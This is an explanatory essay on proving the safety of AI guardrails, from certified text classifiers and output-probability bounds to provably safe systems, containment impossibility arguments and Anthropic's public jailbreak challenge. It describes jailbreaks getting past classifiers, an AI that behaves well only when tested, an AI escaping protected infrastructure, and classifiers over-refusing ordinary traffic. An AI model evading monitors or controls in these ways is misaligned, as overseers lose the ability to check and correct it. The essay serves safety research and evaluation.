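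An inspector can confirm that the comparison in line eight points the right way, that the whole message reaches the model, and that nothing gets through if the model fails to load. The inspector can also record a hash of the weights file, to check later that the company is still running the classifier it tested. But the weights file, which may hold billions of numbers, determines whether a particular insult will score 0.9 or 0.1.

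### No specification for harm

The obvious requirement to prove, that every harmful message scores above 0.5, depends on defining "harmful", which is no easier than defining "fraudulent". *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025), a paper on verifying language models, acknowledges that harmfulness has no complete formal specification.

Even a much narrower category is hard to define. In *NLP Verification*, Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024) consider proposed laws that would require a chatbot to disclose that it is not human when a user asks. Users can word the question in a practically unlimited number of ways, from "Are you a Robot?" to "Am i texting to a real human?", and the chatbot has to recognise all of them to comply every time. People may also disagree about whether two sentences mean the same thing.

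Nobody has a mathematical definition of a cat either, but researchers who verify image classifiers can instead prove local robustness, meaning that small changes to a photograph do not change its classification. This requirement makes sense for images because any set of pixel values is an image and a slightly brighter photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but words cannot be varied by such small amounts.

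The nearest equivalent for text is to count edits, where one edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single character. Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025), in *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, trained a classifier of news articles so that each edit can change its scores only by a limited amount. If the top-scoring topic leads by more than that amount, no single edit can change which topic the classifier picks. The classifier provably gave the right topic for 38.8 percent of articles under any one edit and for 13.9 percent under any two.

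The number of edits is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes, though. Changing one letter turns "I will not hurt you" into "I will now hurt you", and someone can reword a threat completely without making it any less threatening. Guarantees that count changed words, as in *CluCERT* (2025), or that hold with high probability instead of certainty, as in *AdaptDel* (2025), have the same weakness.

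Another option is to make small changes to a sentence's representation, which does consist of numbers. Casadio and colleagues call the difficulty with this the "embedding gap". Most lists of numbers don't represent any sentence, so a proof about a small region around one sentence may cover infinitely many points but almost no other sentences. A larger region contains more sentences, but the proof is more likely to fail, and some of the sentences may have a different meaning. When Casadio and colleagues had a language model rephrase a question about whether the user was talking to a human, one result was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" A classifier that gave the same verdict throughout a region containing both questions would be robust, but wrong about at least one of them.

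### A box around known harmful prompts

Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, use examples of harm in place of a definition. Their method has four steps:

1. They run known harmful prompts through the classifier and record the representation of each.
2. They draw a box around these representations. For each entry i, the box runs from the lowest value in the samples, lᵢ, to the highest, uᵢ.
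3. They calculate the lowest score anywhere in the box.
4. If that score is above the threshold, the classifier blocks every point in the box. Otherwise the box contains at least one point that the classifier allows.

The third step is easy because the head is just a weighted sum followed by the sigmoid. The lowest total in the box is

z_min = Σ min(wᵢlᵢ, wᵢuᵢ) + b

where wᵢ is the weight for entry i. Each term depends on only one entry, so the terms can all reach their minimums at the same point. A positive weight gives its smallest term at the lower bound and a negative weight at the upper bound. Since the sigmoid always increases, the lowest total also gives the lowest score. The calculation is exact, apart from rounding, and needs none of the splitting into cases that makes ACAS Xu's networks slow to verify.

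Suppose that a representation has only two entries, with weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0.5. In the harmful samples, the first entry ranges from 0.2 to 0.8 and the second from 0.1 to 0.9. The first term is smallest when the first entry is 0.2, which gives 0.4. The second is smallest when the second entry is 0.9, which gives −0.9. So

z_min = 0.4 − 0.9 + 0.5 = 0

and the lowest score in the box is 0.5. The box passes if the threshold is 0.4 and fails if it is 0.6.

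A box can fail even if the classifier blocks every sample in it. Suppose this box came from two samples, at (0.2, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.9). They score 0.69 and 0.77, so a classifier with a threshold of 0.6 blocks both. The box still fails at (0.2, 0.9), an empty corner. To reduce this empty space, Kezins and colleagues rotate each box to line up with its samples, an idea from earlier work by Casadio's group. A narrow box along the line between the two samples would pass, because no point on that line scores below 0.69.

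### Every box failed

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, starting from the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B. For the boxes, they used 10,000 harmful samples from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-generated hate speech. They also tested each classifier on 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages from the same collection and used the results to choose the threshold that best separated the two groups.

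| Classifier | Threshold | Harmful test messages blocked | Harmless test messages blocked | Lowest score among the 10,000 harmful samples | Box check | Probabilistic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | 0.070 | Failed | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.002 | Failed | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.80 | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | 0.003 | Failed | 80% |

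The researchers also tried a lower threshold for BERT and GPT-2, and divided the samples into clusters with a smaller box around each, but every classifier still failed. They conclude that all three have "safety holes" and that none offers a strict guarantee against harmful text.

This result was inevitable for the single boxes. Each box contains all 10,000 samples, and each classifier scored at least one of them far below its threshold, so the lowest score in the box had to be below the threshold too. Running the classifier on the samples would have revealed the fault and provided real text as evidence. The misses look genuine, since the two examples that Kezins and colleagues print contain lists of sexist and anti-Chinese stereotypes.

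The failure of the smaller boxes is harder to interpret. The clustering method can leave unusual samples out of every cluster, and Kezins and colleagues do not report whether the low-scoring samples were inside any box, or how many boxes failed. Some may have failed only at an empty corner. Nobody can check, because a failing point cannot be turned back into text, and it may not correspond to any message a person could write.

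The results for Llama show how small tests can mislead. It blocked all 100 harmful test messages, but it gave one of the 10,000 samples a score of 0.003. A classifier that blocks 100 out of 100 randomly chosen messages could still miss up to 3.6 percent of such messages, at 95 percent confidence. That estimate is too favourable for Llama, because the researchers chose the threshold using the same 100 messages.

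The last column comes from a less strict method. Kezins and colleagues fitted bell-shaped distributions to the representations of the harmful samples, then calculated what share of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. For example, if the totals in line six have an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a total of 0, which is one standard deviation below the average, so the coverage is about 84 percent.

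Coverage does not measure the share of harmful messages that a classifier blocks. GPT-2 has the highest coverage, at 90 percent, but performed worst on the test messages, while Llama blocked every harmful test message and has only 80 percent coverage. The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but real representations may not follow a bell curve. Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13 raises its coverage to 100 percent, yet it would still miss the harmful sample that scored 0.070 and would block 59 of the 100 harmless test messages. The share of the 10,000 samples that each classifier missed would be easier to interpret, but Kezins and colleagues do not report it.

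### What a pass would have meant

If a box had passed, the classifier would be guaranteed to block any message whose representation fell inside that box, regardless of wording, which testing could not establish.

But the proof covers only the head. The rest of the network, which has nearly all the weights, determines where each message's representation falls, and the proof doesn't guarantee that a new harmful message will land in the box. In a trial with Llama, Kezins and colleagues drew a box around 9,900 harmful samples, but it contained only 23 percent of the harmful samples they had held back. Each representation has thousands of entries, and a message is outside the box if even one of them is out of range. The samples were also all toxic language, so even a good result would not have covered other harms, such as help with making weapons.

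A classifier that blocks every message would pass for any box, so a pass is informative only alongside the number of harmless messages the classifier blocks. The box for GPT-2 contained many of the harmless test messages, so GPT-2 could have passed only by blocking those too.

Failure by these three classifiers is weak evidence about the ones companies use. All the experiments took only about four hours of computing on graphics processors, and the researchers trained the classifiers on a different dataset from the one they used for the boxes. A company could run the same check on its own classifier, since it needs only the weights and some harmful samples. So far, the public evidence about deployed classifiers comes mainly from red-teaming, such as a public challenge to break Anthropic's.

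### Bounds on what a language model writes

A safety layer has less to catch if the model behind it rarely writes anything harmful, and some researchers have proved bounds on how often a model produces harmful text.

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to probabilities it has calculated. Multiplying the probabilities of the chosen tokens gives the probability of the whole response. BEAVER, the tool built by Wadhwa and colleagues, explores the most probable responses first and applies a fixed check to each. Suppose the responses examined so far that pass the check have a total probability of 0.70, and those that fail have a total of 0.12. The responses that make up the remaining 0.18 could pass or fail, so the probability of an acceptable response is between 0.70 and 0.88. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if this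 probability is below 0.9, so BEAVER can already certify the prompt as risky. These bounds are certain, whereas an estimate from random samples could be wrong by chance.

BEAVER tested five open models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. One test used 300 prompts designed to provoke toxic text. For the smallest model, Qwen3-4B, BEAVER certified 142 prompts as safe and 54 as risky, and left 104 undecided. For the largest, Llama 3.3 70B, it certified one as safe and 279 as risky. Each prompt took about two minutes. A prompt counted as safe if at least 90 percent of the model's responses were acceptable, so up to one in ten could still be toxic.

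Each result applies to one set of weights, one prompt and one randomness setting, and the tested responses were at most 32 tokens long. The number of possible responses grows quickly with length, and Wadhwa and colleagues leave longer ones for future work. They also estimated how often a model is risky across a large collection of prompts by testing a random sample from it. That estimate doesn't extend to new prompts an attacker might invent.

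To check for toxicity, BEAVER used Detoxify, a trained classifier, with a cut-off of 0.5. The proof therefore bounds how often a model writes something that Detoxify scores as toxic. If Detoxify misses an insult, the insult counts as acceptable in the proof. Wadhwa and colleagues respond that benchmarks and red-teaming use the same checks. That is a fair defence of BEAVER as a replacement for sampling, but the classifier's mistakes still carry over into the proof.

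In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) search directly for harmful responses to a single prompt and add up their probabilities. However badly the search performs, the total can't exceed the true probability of harm. For one prompt, they proved that a small Llama model gives a harmful answer at least six times in ten million, while random sampling with the same computing budget found no harmful answers. This minimum can show that a model is unsafe, but not that it is safe. The check for harm was also crude. In one experiment, it classed an answer about hacking as harmful if the answer named any of three programs, one of which is a general networking tool.

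These bounds all concern particular prompts. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, built a safety layer with a proof that covers every possible prompt, as the proof by Moon and Varshney covers every possible action. Their layer, VALID, keeps a chatbot on a topic such as medicine. It uses a small "guide" model, trained only on text about that topic, which never sees the user's prompt. When the chatbot proposes a response y, VALID compares the probability that the chatbot gave y with the probability G(y) that the guide gives it. If the chatbot's is more than 2^(kN) times larger, where N is the number of tokens and k sets the strictness, VALID rejects the response and lets the chatbot try again, up to T attempts in all. For every prompt,

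probability of giving the response y ≤ 2^(kN) × T × G(y)

VALID accepts y only if the chatbot's probability for it is at most 2^(kN) × G(y), so the chance that one attempt produces y and VALID accepts it can't be higher than that. Making T attempts multiplies the chance by at most T. The resulting limit, T × 2^(kN) × G(y), doesn't depend on the prompt, so no wording of the prompt can raise it. For a response of 10 tokens with G(y) = 2⁻⁶⁰, k = 2 and one attempt, the limit is 2⁻⁴⁰, which is less than one in a trillion.

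In a test on medical questions, Emde and colleagues could guarantee that each off-topic response in their test set had a probability of at most one in 100,000, but VALID then also rejected 15 percent of legitimate responses. The system's score on a medical benchmark fell from 73.4 to 66.7 percent.

Each limit applies to one exact wording, and there are many ways to word an off-topic answer. If a trillion wordings each had a limit of one in ten billion, the limits would add up to 100, which restricts nothing because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that they can't calculate the total, so they report the highest limit for any single response in a test set.

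VALID also checks whether a response is on topic, not whether it is harmful. The guide isn't given the question, so VALID might let a tax chatbot answer "Once a year" to someone who asks how often to shower. The guide also captures meaning poorly, and Emde and colleagues expect that it often can't distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning. VALID might therefore accept dangerous advice about a drug from a medical chatbot as readily as the correct advice.

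## The proposal to accept only AI actions that carry a proof

Proving anything useful about a large learned model has turned out to be very hard. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), MIT physicist Max Tegmark and AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose leaving the proving to the AI. Before running a program or operating a machine, an AI system would have to supply a mathematical proof that doing so was safe, and a simple checker would refuse any request without a valid proof. Tegmark and Omohundro believe this is the only way to be sure of controlling AI systems more capable than people.

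### A checker that does not have to trust the AI

Finding an answer is often much harder than checking one. Most people would need a while to find two whole numbers above 1 that multiply to 8,051, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 is right. Finding a proof may likewise take enormous effort, because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. Yet Tegmark and Omohundro point to a checker for MetaMath, a language for formal mathematics, that has only about 300 lines of Python. As with lean-zip, nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro say the AI may write the program and the proof, "but not the proof-checker". The fault that programmers found in Lean's kernel in July 2026 shows that even a small checker needs scrutiny.

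Tegmark and Omohundro's plan builds on proof-carrying code, which George Necula introduced in the 1990s. Each program comes with a proof that running it will meet certain requirements. They would extend this to machines with secure chips that check every request against formal rules before the machine acts. A graphics processor would run only certified programs, a drone would take off only with a proof that the flight was safe, and a DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences proved safe. People would still write the requirements, with help from AI.

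Tegmark and Omohundro were also among the 17 authors of a broader proposal the following year. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of systems with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects the world, including what is uncertain
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
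- a verifier, which produces a checkable guarantee that the system meets the specification, according to the world model.

For the household's bill-paying agent, the world model might be that `bank.send` moves the stated amount and that nothing else can move money. The specification is that no transfer exceeds 500 dollars, and the verifier confirms that the ten-line wrapper ensures this. The verifier can't detect an error in the world model, which is the route gap (for example, the agent also has the banking password), or an error in the specification, which is the rule gap.

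Dalrymple and colleagues would accept an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of an absolute guarantee, or an estimate of that limit that gets more accurate with more computing. Society would decide how much risk to allow, for example how many accidents of a given size per year.

They want such guarantees because tests are reliable only if the inputs in use are similar to those tested. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. A very capable system might also recognise when it is being tested and behave well only then.

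Tegmark and Omohundro also argue from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement that is true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. But a system may be safe even though nobody will ever manage to prove it. A computer has a finite number of states, so in principle an engineer could prove a property by checking them all, but even a small computer has far too many to check.

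### What researchers have built so far

Tegmark and Omohundro expected AI to make proofs much easier to produce, and it has, as the lean-zip project showed. Like their proposal, PocketFlow's verified wrapper doesn't require anyone to trust the model, but its developers verified the wrapper once instead of having the model supply a proof for each action.

Pairing an untrusted AI with a trusted checker has gone furthest in mathematics. In October 2026, OpenAI published a large collection of AI-written results, some with proofs in Lean. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) compares them with the attack on Hugging Face that July. "This theorem has a proof" is a Σ₁ statement, which claims that something exists, so one example is enough to prove it. "Nothing can escape from this sandbox" is a Π₁ statement, which covers every input and any length of time, so no list of tests can prove it, though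 a single escape disproves it. Mathematicians conclude little from a failed search for a proof, whereas defenders often treat a record of failed attacks as evidence that a sandbox is secure.

Tegmark has also tried to turn a learned model into a program that people can verify. In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, he describes how he and Ziming Liu trained a small network to add binary numbers. An automated system then studied the network and wrote Python code that did the same job, and they proved in Dafny that the code adds any two numbers correctly. The proof covers only the Python code, so the network itself could still make mistakes. Unlike addition, "harmful" also has no exact definition to check code against.

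There seems to be no public example of the full arrangement, in which a general-purpose AI supplies a proof for each action in the physical world and secure hardware blocks any action without one.

### Dickson's objections

Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that proofs about the physical world will at best cover rough approximations of it over short periods. Physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of formal rules, so a proof has no exact premises to start from.

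Omohundro replied that known physics accounts for everything in ordinary experience, and that each branch of engineering has its own precise models. A proof also doesn't have to simulate every moment. His example is a weight on a spring. If the weight has mass m, speed v and distance x from its resting point, and the spring has stiffness k, the total energy is

E = ½mv² + ½kx²

The spring accelerates the weight by −kx/m, so E never changes. Since ½mv² can't be negative, ½kx² can't exceed E, which means x never exceeds √(2E/k). With a stiffness of 2 newtons per metre and an energy of 4 joules, the weight will never be more than 2 metres from its resting point, however long it swings.

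This is a good answer to the point about short periods, but it depends on finding a quantity like E. Nobody knows of one that limits what a virus does in a lung, or what people do after reading a message. Knowing the laws of physics is little help when nobody can calculate these effects from them. Omohundro accepts that the behaviour of intelligent systems will be hard to predict in detail, and proposes proving instead that they stay within set limits.

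His other example was bridges, many of which have lasted for centuries. Engineers have reliable rules for designing them. A proof assistant could confirm that a new design follows every rule, so nobody would have to trust the AI that produced it.

A proof that a bridge follows the rules is only as good as the rules, though, and engineers learned many of those from failures. Dalrymple and colleagues report that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, compared with less than 0.4 percent per decade after the theory improved. An AI system working against its developers might also search for weaknesses in the design, unlike the wind and traffic that a bridge has to withstand. The developers may not get the chance to learn from early disasters.

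Dickson also objected that a proof about the future needs data about the present, which is often unavailable. A proof that a drug is safe for a particular patient might need measurements of the patient's body that no doctor can make. Tegmark and Omohundro list reliable sensors as an unsolved problem, and suggest using several sensors that check one another and sign their readings cryptographically. A signature can show that nobody altered a reading, but the sensor may still have measured the wrong thing. Dalrymple and colleagues propose a world model that, where possible, overestimates the range of what might happen. The proof could then cover every state consistent with the measurements, but the less the engineers know, the more often it will be impossible to prove that a safe action is safe.

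Another objection was that formal verification of physical systems has few precedents. Omohundro agreed that the rare use of formal methods is some evidence of big challenges. But he expected AI to bring much more powerful attackers, which would make proofs more necessary. He also expected AI to become much better at mathematics, which would make proofs easier to produce. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026, a forecast that has held up fairly well.

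### Hatfield-Dodds's objections

Zac Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a tool for testing Python programs. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, he says he likes formal verification but some of its advocates claim too much for it. He considers the weights of even a fairly small language model, with a few billion parameters, far beyond what verification tools can handle.

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the systems people eventually deploy will generally not be neural networks, because developers will use networks to discover good methods and then rewrite those methods as ordinary code. They argue that this needn't make the systems slower or less capable, since networks are better than ordinary code at learning, not at running what they have learned. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that explicit software will match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The experiment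 with addition doesn't settle this, because people already knew how to write a program that adds. Nobody has extracted a readable program that can hold a conversation as well as a language model.

He also argues that a proof that an AI system is safe according to a world model is convincing only if the model matches the world, so someone has to show that it does. He would rather researchers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that tests need strong assumptions too, such as that conditions in use will stay like those in the test. A written world model at least gives critics definite assumptions to challenge, but it may be so large that few people can read it, and an error in it would affect every proof that relies on it.

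Hatfield-Dodds welcomes the use of AI to write verified software but doesn't think it can replace work on the safety of AI itself. Someone could take an AI designed only to answer questions, repeatedly ask it what to do next, and feed its answers to a robot. Omohundro would address this sort of problem by putting the checks in the infrastructure, so that the robot would reject any command that came without a proof. This works only if the robot has such a check. Omohundro acknowledges that an AI could hide and gather resources outside the protected infrastructure, and he expects the most dangerous period to be before such infrastructure is universal.

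### What to prove about a DNA synthesis machine

The two sides differ most clearly over the DNA synthesis machine. A terrorist might use AI to design a virus and order its DNA from a laboratory. Tegmark and Omohundro would require a proof of safety before the machine makes anything. They also say that AI systems for biochemical design should produce only designs that are "provably safe for humans".

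Hatfield-Dodds says this would require a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Biologists don't know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, and he thinks a real proof would also need quantum chemistry.

Whether he is right depends on what has to be proved. The machine could require a valid signature from a licensed customer, or check that the requested sequence doesn't match any on a list of known dangerous ones. Ordinary code can do both, and engineers could prove that the code does them correctly. These checks resemble Omohundro's approach to bridges, where the proof shows only that a design follows the experts' rules. He has also described his aim as protecting infrastructure from attack, which is more modest than proving that everything a machine produces is harmless.

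Engineers need a model of the machine to prove that nobody can operate it without a key, but to prove that a new sequence won't harm anyone, they need a model of every human body it might enter and everything it might do there. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is difficult to define formally, although researchers have proposed definitions. The world model could classify a sequence as dangerous whenever biologists can't rule out harm, but the machine would then reject most new sequences, including those for new vaccines.

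Tegmark and Omohundro compare their policy to the licensing of medicines, where a company must satisfy experts that a drug is safe before selling it. But drug companies show this with trials on people and statistics about side effects, because nobody can prove a drug safe from a model of the body. The comparison therefore supports requiring evidence before release, but not requiring that the evidence be a proof.

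### Rice's theorem

A different objection is that mathematics rules out verification altogether. Most versions of this argument start from Rice's theorem of 1953. Under this theorem, if some programs behave in a certain way and others don't, no single method can decide for every program whether it behaves that way.

The proof uses an earlier result by Alan Turing, that no method can always tell whether a program will eventually stop. If such a method existed, a programmer could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses the method to check whether p stops when given its own text. D then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, it runs forever if the answer is that it stops, and stops if the answer is that it doesn't. The answer is wrong in both cases, so no such method can exist.

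Rice's theorem follows by combining programs. This version adapts an example from CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk:

```python
def combined():
    simulate(p)    # p can be any program
    bank.send("savings", "stranger", 10000)
```

Here `simulate` runs p step by step without letting it touch the account. If p stops, the next line sends 10,000 dollars. Otherwise, the program never reaches that line. So a method that could tell, for every program, whether it ever sends more than 500 dollars could also tell whether p stops, which Turing proved impossible. The same construction works for any other property if the last line becomes a program that has the property when a program that does nothing lacks it, and lacks the property otherwise.

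The theorem rules out a single method that gives the right answer for every program, but it allows proofs about particular programs, such as the proof that the ten-line bank wrapper never sends more than 500 dollars at once. CSER's researchers make the same point about mathematics, where no procedure can settle every statement but Pythagoras' theorem can still be proved.

Tegmark and Omohundro's checker doesn't need to decide whether every program is safe either. It only has to confirm that a supplied proof is valid, and it can refuse any request that comes without one. But Rice's theorem still implies that some safe programs have no proof. If they all had one, a computer could search through all possible proofs while also running the program. Eventually it would either find a proof or see the program do something unsafe, so it could decide whether any program is safe, which contradicts the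 theorem.

### Containment and self-modification

In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016), Alfonseca and colleagues apply this reasoning to AI. They show that even if programmers had written a perfect set of rules for preventing harm to people, no computer could always tell whether running a program on given data would cause harm. A program could simulate another one and cause harm only if that one stops, so deciding about harm in every case would mean deciding whether every program stops. They conclude that no method of containment can be guaranteed to work on a superintelligent AI.

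This also rules out only a general method. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can contain powerful AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that the proof works only for arbitrary programs. Alfonseca and colleagues must therefore also assume that a superintelligent AI might run any program as part of its work. CSER's researchers reply that developers could build an AI that doesn't run arbitrary programs, but add that its behaviour could still be very hard to predict in practice.

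The assumption is more realistic now than it was in 2016, because many AI agents write programs and run them. But a safety layer doesn't have to predict what such a program will do if it can stop the program from doing it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a monitor can enforce a rule without mistakes if the rule forbids a definite set of actions and the monitor can see and stop every action. In the example above, the monitor lets the program run and blocks the transfer if the program reaches it, so it never needs to know whether p stops. This doesn't work if the harm lies in the content of a message, because the monitor then has to judge the message before letting it through.

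*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the argument in two directions, one of which concerns finite systems. Rice's theorem is not an obstacle for these. A computer can in principle verify one fixed finite system by checking every case, though this may take impossibly long, as it would for the roughly 10⁴⁴ positions in chess. However, Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no single method can decide, for every formal property, whether it holds in all finite systems.

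The other concerns AI systems that rewrite themselves. Gumbau Mezquita proves that, under broad conditions, no method can always tell whether a system's next change to itself will preserve its safety. He concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting guarantee of safety.

That conclusion is too strong. If the household replaces the model in its bill-paying agent every week but never changes the wrapper, the agent's behaviour keeps changing, but the proof still shows that no transfer through the wrapper exceeds 500 dollars. A system could also accept a change to itself only if the change came with a proof that it preserved the safety property. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this option and notes that the system would have to pause for each check and forgo some safe changes because their proofs were too long. These are real drawbacks, but they don't make a lasting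 guarantee impossible.

He also proves that if a verifier checks only a system's behaviour on a finite set of inputs, some unsafe system will pass. This is a sound argument against relying on tests alone, but it doesn't apply to a verifier that analyses the program itself, as Dafny does.

### Vassilev's proof about guardrails

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at NIST, the American standards agency, reached a conclusion that sounds more damaging to safety layers. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* reports it as a proof that, for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt will make an AI disregard them. Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, bases the main theorem on these assumptions:

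- The AI system accepts prompts of any length and has unlimited computing power.
- The policy forbids infinitely many prompts, since anyone can make a forbidden prompt longer.
- The guardrails work as a checker that accepts a statement only if it is true and comes with a proof the checker can verify.

The proof also needs a program that can go through the forbidden prompts one by one. The proof adapts an argument that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974. It uses a large number n and, for each forbidden prompt x, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits".

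1. There are only finitely many programs of n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. There are infinitely many forbidden prompts, so the statement is true for infinitely many of them.
2. Write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
3. This program is short, because n appears in it only once. If n is a million, writing it takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020.
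4. If the program ever output a prompt x, a program of 10,020 bits would have produced something that supposedly needs more than a million. The statement would be false, but the checker accepts only true statements. So the checker never accepts a proof of any such statement, even though infinitely many of them are true.

This argument is sound, but the truths that the checker can't prove are about the length of programs, not about whether a prompt is forbidden. Vassilev's further conclusion that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy doesn't follow. For example, a policy that forbids every prompt containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many prompts and meets the other assumptions, so it has unprovable truths of this kind. But one line of code can search for the word and block every forbidden prompt. People could still ask about explosives in other words, but that is a fault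 in the policy and is unrelated to the theorem.

Vassilev gives a second version for real systems, which limit the length of prompts. That makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a list of all the forbidden ones would in principle be a perfect filter, though nobody could write out the list or test every entry. In one case of that proof, short programs can produce every forbidden prompt, so the statement about program length is false and a checker is correct not to accept it.

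Vassilev's theorems therefore rule out a checker that can prove every truth about program length. They don't rule out a proof that a particular guardrail enforces a particular rule, and they don't show that every guardrail has a weakness. Vassilev recommends that developers keep looking for prompts that defeat their guardrails, update the guardrails, and limit the damage when one fails, until finding a new weakness takes more resources than attackers have. This advice is sensible, but the evidence for it comes from people repeatedly getting past real guardrails rather than from the theorems.

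Amer and colleagues are more careful about what a filter can do. They consider a language model that can produce any text and a policy that divides all texts into forbidden and permitted ones. They prove that a perfect filter exists exactly when some method can decide for every text whether the policy forbids it. A perfect filter can therefore enforce a list of banned phrases, but not a rule against every false statement of arithmetic or every program that would ever delete a file. The theorem applies only to policies that specify a definite set of texts, so it gives no such result for "harmful".

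### A wrapper that refuses everything

Anyone can write a wrapper that is provably safe:

```python
def allow(action):
    return False
```

A one-line proof shows that the wrapper never allows a harmful action, under any definition of "harmful", because it allows no actions. The agent can't spend the household's savings, but it can't pay any bills either. A company could truthfully advertise these two lines of code as a safety layer with "a proof that it never allows a harmful action".

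A better specification also requires the wrapper to let permitted requests through. For the bank wrapper, it would require that every whole-number request from 1 to 500 reaches the bank and that no other request does. The ten-line wrapper meets both conditions, and the two-line wrapper fails the first. Safety and usefulness don't conflict here, because a simple comparison separates the permitted requests from the forbidden ones.

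When no method can separate forbidden texts from permitted ones, a developer can choose which mistakes a filter makes but can't avoid them all. Amer and colleagues prove that any filter that blocks every forbidden text must also block infinitely many permitted ones, and any filter that lets through every permitted text must also let through infinitely many forbidden ones.

"Infinitely many" may still be rare in practice. Suppose a bank's filter restricts a chatbot that could discuss anything to 200 answers, all approved by the staff, which cover 99 percent of what customers ask. The filter lets no forbidden answer through, provided the staff made no mistakes, but it fails one customer in a hundred and the chatbot can no longer discuss anything outside the list. Amer and colleagues show that some filter of this sort exists for any policy and any fixed pattern of use, however low the acceptable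 rate of wrongful refusals. So their theorem sets no minimum on a filter's average error rate.

Refusals can also do harm. Amer and colleagues point out that a blocked text may contain a warning or a remedy, or reveal a fault in the policy. A DNA synthesis machine that refuses every unfamiliar sequence would block both an unknown virus and the vaccine against it.

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's proposal, the machine would refuse even safe actions if nobody had proved them safe. As AI gets better at finding proofs, it should refuse fewer of them, even with an equally strict checker. This would help most with software and access controls, where engineers can write down both the requirement and an accurate model of the system. Better provers can't do much to show that a new DNA sequence is safe until biologists can model what it does in the body.

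## A public challenge to break Anthropic's classifiers

Even when nobody can prove that a safety layer works, its developer can test it by inviting people to break it. For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to get past a pair of guardrail classifiers and make a Claude model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic published the results, along with those of an earlier test with selected participants, in enough detail to work out how much we can conclude from such a test.

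### The classifiers and the first test

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes a design with two classifiers. One reads what the user types. The other reads the model's answer as the model writes it, estimates after every token how likely the full answer is to be harmful, and cuts the answer off if the estimate gets too high. Anthropic trained both on examples that a language model wrote to fit a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and forbidden content. The list permits recipes for mustard, for example, but forbids recipes for mustard gas. An inspector can read the constitution to learn what Anthropic wanted the classifiers to learn, but can't tell from it what they actually learned.

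A jailbreak is a way to get a model to give answers that its developer has tried to block. Anthropic designed the classifiers mainly to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question in a subject. Sharma and colleagues argue that an amateur trying to make a weapon would need detailed answers to a long series of questions and could not tell when an answer was wrong, so a jailbreak that worked on only a few questions would be of little use. The programmer Simon Willison found this goal disappointing, because a jailbreak that worked on only some questions would still reveal worrying gaps. He has a point, since a chemist who already knows most of the steps may need only one answer.

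For the first test, Anthropic selected 405 people from 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Over two months, 183 of them actively took part. They tried to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model graded the answers, and an answer counted if it contained at least half the relevant detail that a model without safeguards would give. Sharma and colleagues estimate that the participants spent 4,720 hours on the task, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The estimate relies partly on the participants' own reports, so it may be too high.

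None of the 113 submitted reports answered all ten questions, and only nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no report answered more than five. Four reports answered the hardest question and more than 30 answered the easiest, so a different set of ten could have produced a noticeably different result.

The tested version also refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical. Anthropic then trained a version that refused only about 19 more conversations in a sample of 5,000, an increase of 0.38 percentage points. This version blocked more than 95 percent of a large set of automatically generated attacks, compared with 14 percent for the model alone, but the 183 participants had not attacked it.

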